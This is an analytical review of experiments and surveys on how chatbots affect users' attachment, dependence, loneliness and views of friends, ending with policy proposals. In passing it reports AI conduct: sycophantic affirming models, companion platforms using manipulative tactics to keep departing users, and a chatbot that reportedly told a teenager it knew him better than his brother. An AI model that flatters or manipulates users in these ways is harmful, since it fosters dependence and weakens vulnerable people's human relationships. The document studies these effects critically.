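Since the topics were random, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations made people more willing to confide in an AI. But the table shows that the personal group was already 11 points more willing than the non-personal group before the trial began. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have dropped out when they had to do it every day. The researchers adjusted for the initial preference, but this can't fully correct for selective dropout.

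These are also stated preferences. In the trial, topic had no significant effect on how much people socialised, so the shift had not measurably reduced their contact with others by the end of the month.

Shi and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer AI afterwards if the chatbot had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. But the trial did not randomly vary these behaviors. Users who confide more give the chatbot more feelings to validate, and they may already be warming to it.

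In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose it again. However, 67.7% of the AI group had wanted an AI beforehand, so that group barely changed. In the human group, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people finding that talking to a human stranger was better and less judgmental than they had expected.

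### Less enjoyable but harder to leave

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B as it produced text:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

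Here h is the model's normal activity, v is the direction that makes it more relationship-seeking, and λ is how much of v is added. At λ = 1 the model was very warm, joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences. At λ = -1 it was cold and formal.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned emotional or political topics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. The table shows average effects in points out of 100.

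| Response | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | -4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

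Whether people saw the model as a friend depended more on its manner than on the topic of conversation, but the topic had more effect on whether they relied on it. People may rely on a chatbot mainly because they have brought it a personal problem, even if it isn't especially warm.

If social responses to chatbots depend on novelty, people should enjoy a chatbot less over time and mind losing it less. Enjoyment did follow this pattern for the relationship-seeking models. Their lead over colder models in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, partly because people came to like the colder models more. But sadness when conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with more relationship-seeking models.

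The rise came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the end of a routine more than a steadily growing attachment. It also occurred with the cold models, which suggests that a social manner was not the only cause. A comparison group that did a daily crossword for the month would have shown how much people miss any pleasant routine.

The wish for future companionship is harder to explain in this way. The end of the study affected everyone, yet people who had talked to relationship-seeking models wanted AI companionship more than those who had talked to cold ones. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's manner made no significant difference a month later.

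Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over the month, their ratings of how much they liked the model fell while their ratings of sadness when conversations ended rose. That figure needs caution, since a quarter of people would fit this profile if both ratings went up or down at random. The difference between conditions is better evidence. About one more person fitted the profile for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one.

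The researchers also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did so. After a single conversation, the odds were about half as high, which implies that around 28% said goodbye. The goodbyes after one conversation look like the ordinary courtesy that CASA describes, whereas the additional ones suggest that some attachment had built up over the month. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and goodbyes were fairly common even with the coldest model, so they do not always indicate affection.

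Using relationship-seeking AI for a month did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health compared with using the colder versions. People felt slightly better right after conversations with it, but the benefit shrank over time.

### Comparing the chatbot with friends

A chatbot could also affect how people see their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

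People who used the affirming model became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than with the neutral model (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70, d = 0.20), although they spent about as much time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by humans than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the affirming group. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so someone who was unhappy with their friends for another reason could have given the same answers. The researchers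 also compared two chatbots with each other, which does not show that using a chatbot makes people less satisfied than using none.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt slightly more understood by the affirming and neutral models as the three weeks went on, whereas Kirk and colleagues found in the British trial that feelings of understanding and connection declined. Ibrahim and colleagues used a different model and let people choose their topics, while half of the British participants had to discuss politics. The studies also used different measures, so it isn't clear whether people generally come to feel more or less understood by a chatbot.

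### Two weeks without AI

Trials that give people a chatbot can't easily show what established users have given up for it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the services.

The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.19), and saw more people in person. The effect on loneliness was small, but it was still present two weeks after the break ended, at 0.16 standard deviations. In the one-day group, 26% of participants did not finish, compared with 14% in the fourteen-day group, though estimates that adjusted for this were similar. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have given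 something up for two weeks may want to believe it did them good.

Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Some of those who gave it up said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. If the result is right, a chatbot can make people lonelier even if they treat it purely as a tool, because it answers questions they would otherwise have asked someone else. A search engine or a cookbook could have the same effect, so CASA isn't needed to explain it.

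In the same trial, Zhao and colleagues found that losing ChatGPT for two weeks had no significant effect on regular users' emotional state. If these users had been emotionally dependent on it, the loss should have upset them. However, the trial recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent, and participants knew they would soon get the chatbot back.

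Afterwards, those who had taken the longer break reported using ChatGPT less than the other group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. People's reports of their habits may therefore be a poor substitute for usage records.

### Companion apps and loneliness

Most of the evidence that companion apps relieve loneliness comes from measurements taken straight after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, reports a week-long study in which people were less lonely after each session with a chatbot than before it. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. In another experiment, described in the 2026 journal version, talking to a person was the only alternative that relieved loneliness as much as the AI companion did.

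That equality may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. This is one of the few human-machine comparisons to last more than a day, and its result counts against the media equation. But a fellow student can become a real friend and may need support in return. The advantage may come from what a person can offer over time, even if a chatbot's individual messages are just as kind.

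Guingrich and Graziano also found no overall effect of three weeks with Replika on loneliness or social health, compared with word games. With about 78 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences above about d = 0.45. The chatbot users wanted company more than the word-game players after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but not at the end. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). So a few weeks with a companion app don't necessarily create a habit, and people can form one without a social partner.

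Longer studies are less encouraging, but they are observational. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Measuring people repeatedly helps establish which change came first, but it can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that first leads someone to a chatbot and then leaves them with fewer friends.

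*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. But 63% of the sample was missing from the second survey, so this result depends heavily on statistical corrections for who stayed. A quarter of those surveyed again had stopped using chatbots, so many users can give them up.

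### Losing a familiar chatbot

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of how emotional dependence on the chatbot Replika can harm users. Users experienced Replika as intimate and always present, and reported intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship. The study is good evidence that strong attachment exists, but it doesn't show how common it is, because it looked specifically at harm.

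Researchers can also learn more from a change of personality than from an outage, because an outage takes away a useful service as well as a companion. If the chatbot still works but no longer seems like the same character, users' grief can't come only from losing its practical help. Researchers could measure this by asking randomly chosen users to switch to an equally capable model with another personality, and recording how they felt before and after. They would have to exclude people whom the switch might seriously distress, which would make the average reaction look milder.

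### When attachment might be good for users

Attachment is not necessarily harmful. People also grow less excited about human friends over time while becoming more attached to them. Someone with nobody to talk to at night may be better off with a chatbot they are fond of than with no company. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who preferred to confide in an AI did so mainly because they expected it to be less judgmental than a stranger, which is a sensible reason.

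*Irresponsible Counselors* also describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. A single score for harm or benefit would misrepresent them. They may value the comfort enough to accept the dependence, or they may now need the chatbot because it has replaced other sources of comfort. To find out which, researchers would have to know what company these users had before they started using the chatbot.

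The strongest concern is about chatbots that become a user's only confidant. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family said the chatbot had claimed to know him better than his brother did. Trials of ten minutes a day in monitored adults can't show how often such a relationship develops or what it does to vulnerable teenagers, so small average effects are compatible with serious harm to a few people.

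### Which features make a difference

Some features that people blame for dependence have had little effect in trials, while others have not had a proper test.

| Feature | Randomly varied over several weeks? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, relationship-seeking manner | Yes | More attachment, strongest at a moderate dose |
| Personal or emotional topics | Yes | More reliance and more willingness to confide in AI |
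| Affirming the user's views | Yes | AI advice preferred nearly as much as advice from friends |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Yes | Little effect on attachment |
| Voice | Yes | No significant effect on dependence or loneliness |
| Discouraging goodbyes | No | Unknown |
| Repeated reminders that it is an AI | No | Unknown |

The result for memory is surprising, but Akbulut and colleagues also found that closeness grew about as fast without memory. In the British trial, people clearly noticed when the model remembered them (83.6 against 33.0 out of 100). Relationship-seeking models seemed more personalised even without memory, so a warm manner may give people much of the feeling of being known. A month may still be too short for memory to matter, since a model with years of memories about someone is harder to replace.

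Kirk and colleagues tested a relationship-seeking manner that included expressions of feeling, humour and claims of personal experience. Their trial can't show which of these mattered. Attachment peaked when the strength of this manner, λ, was 0.5, and the strongest setting put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would have moved it closer to the peak.

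Shi and colleagues report that companion platforms use manipulative tactics to keep users who try to leave. These tactics may well lengthen a conversation, but a trial would have to vary them to show whether they cause dependence, measured by whether users come back more often or find it harder to stop. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Disclosure protects people who are mistaken about what they are talking to, but it may do little about attachment, since the participants in these trials became attached to models they knew were AI.

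Shi and colleagues want the rules to cover general-purpose chatbots and to limit their memory in emotional conversations. They also propose notices when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and prompts to talk to a friend or a professional. The trials support covering general-purpose chatbots more than they support limiting memory. ChatGPT and GPT-4o changed people's preferences even though they weren't sold as companions, whereas memory made little difference. Prompts to contact other people seem promising, given what happened when regular users went without AI, but these trials didn't test them.

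OpenAI has promised to test its models for sycophancy, one feature that has affected users over several weeks. But a developer that only scores individual replies could miss effects on attachment, because the relationship-seeking manner had no detectable effect on goodbyes or future companionship after one conversation. First impressions would also overstate how appealing users found the warm models after a month. Developers would need to follow users for weeks and measure changes in their other relationships, as well as whether they return.

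Some developers let users choose between a warm and a businesslike tone. This respects users' preferences, but it does little to prevent dependence if they choose after a short trial, when warmth is most attractive. Developers could offer the choice again after a month, when users know how much they still enjoy the chatbot and whether they want to depend on it less.
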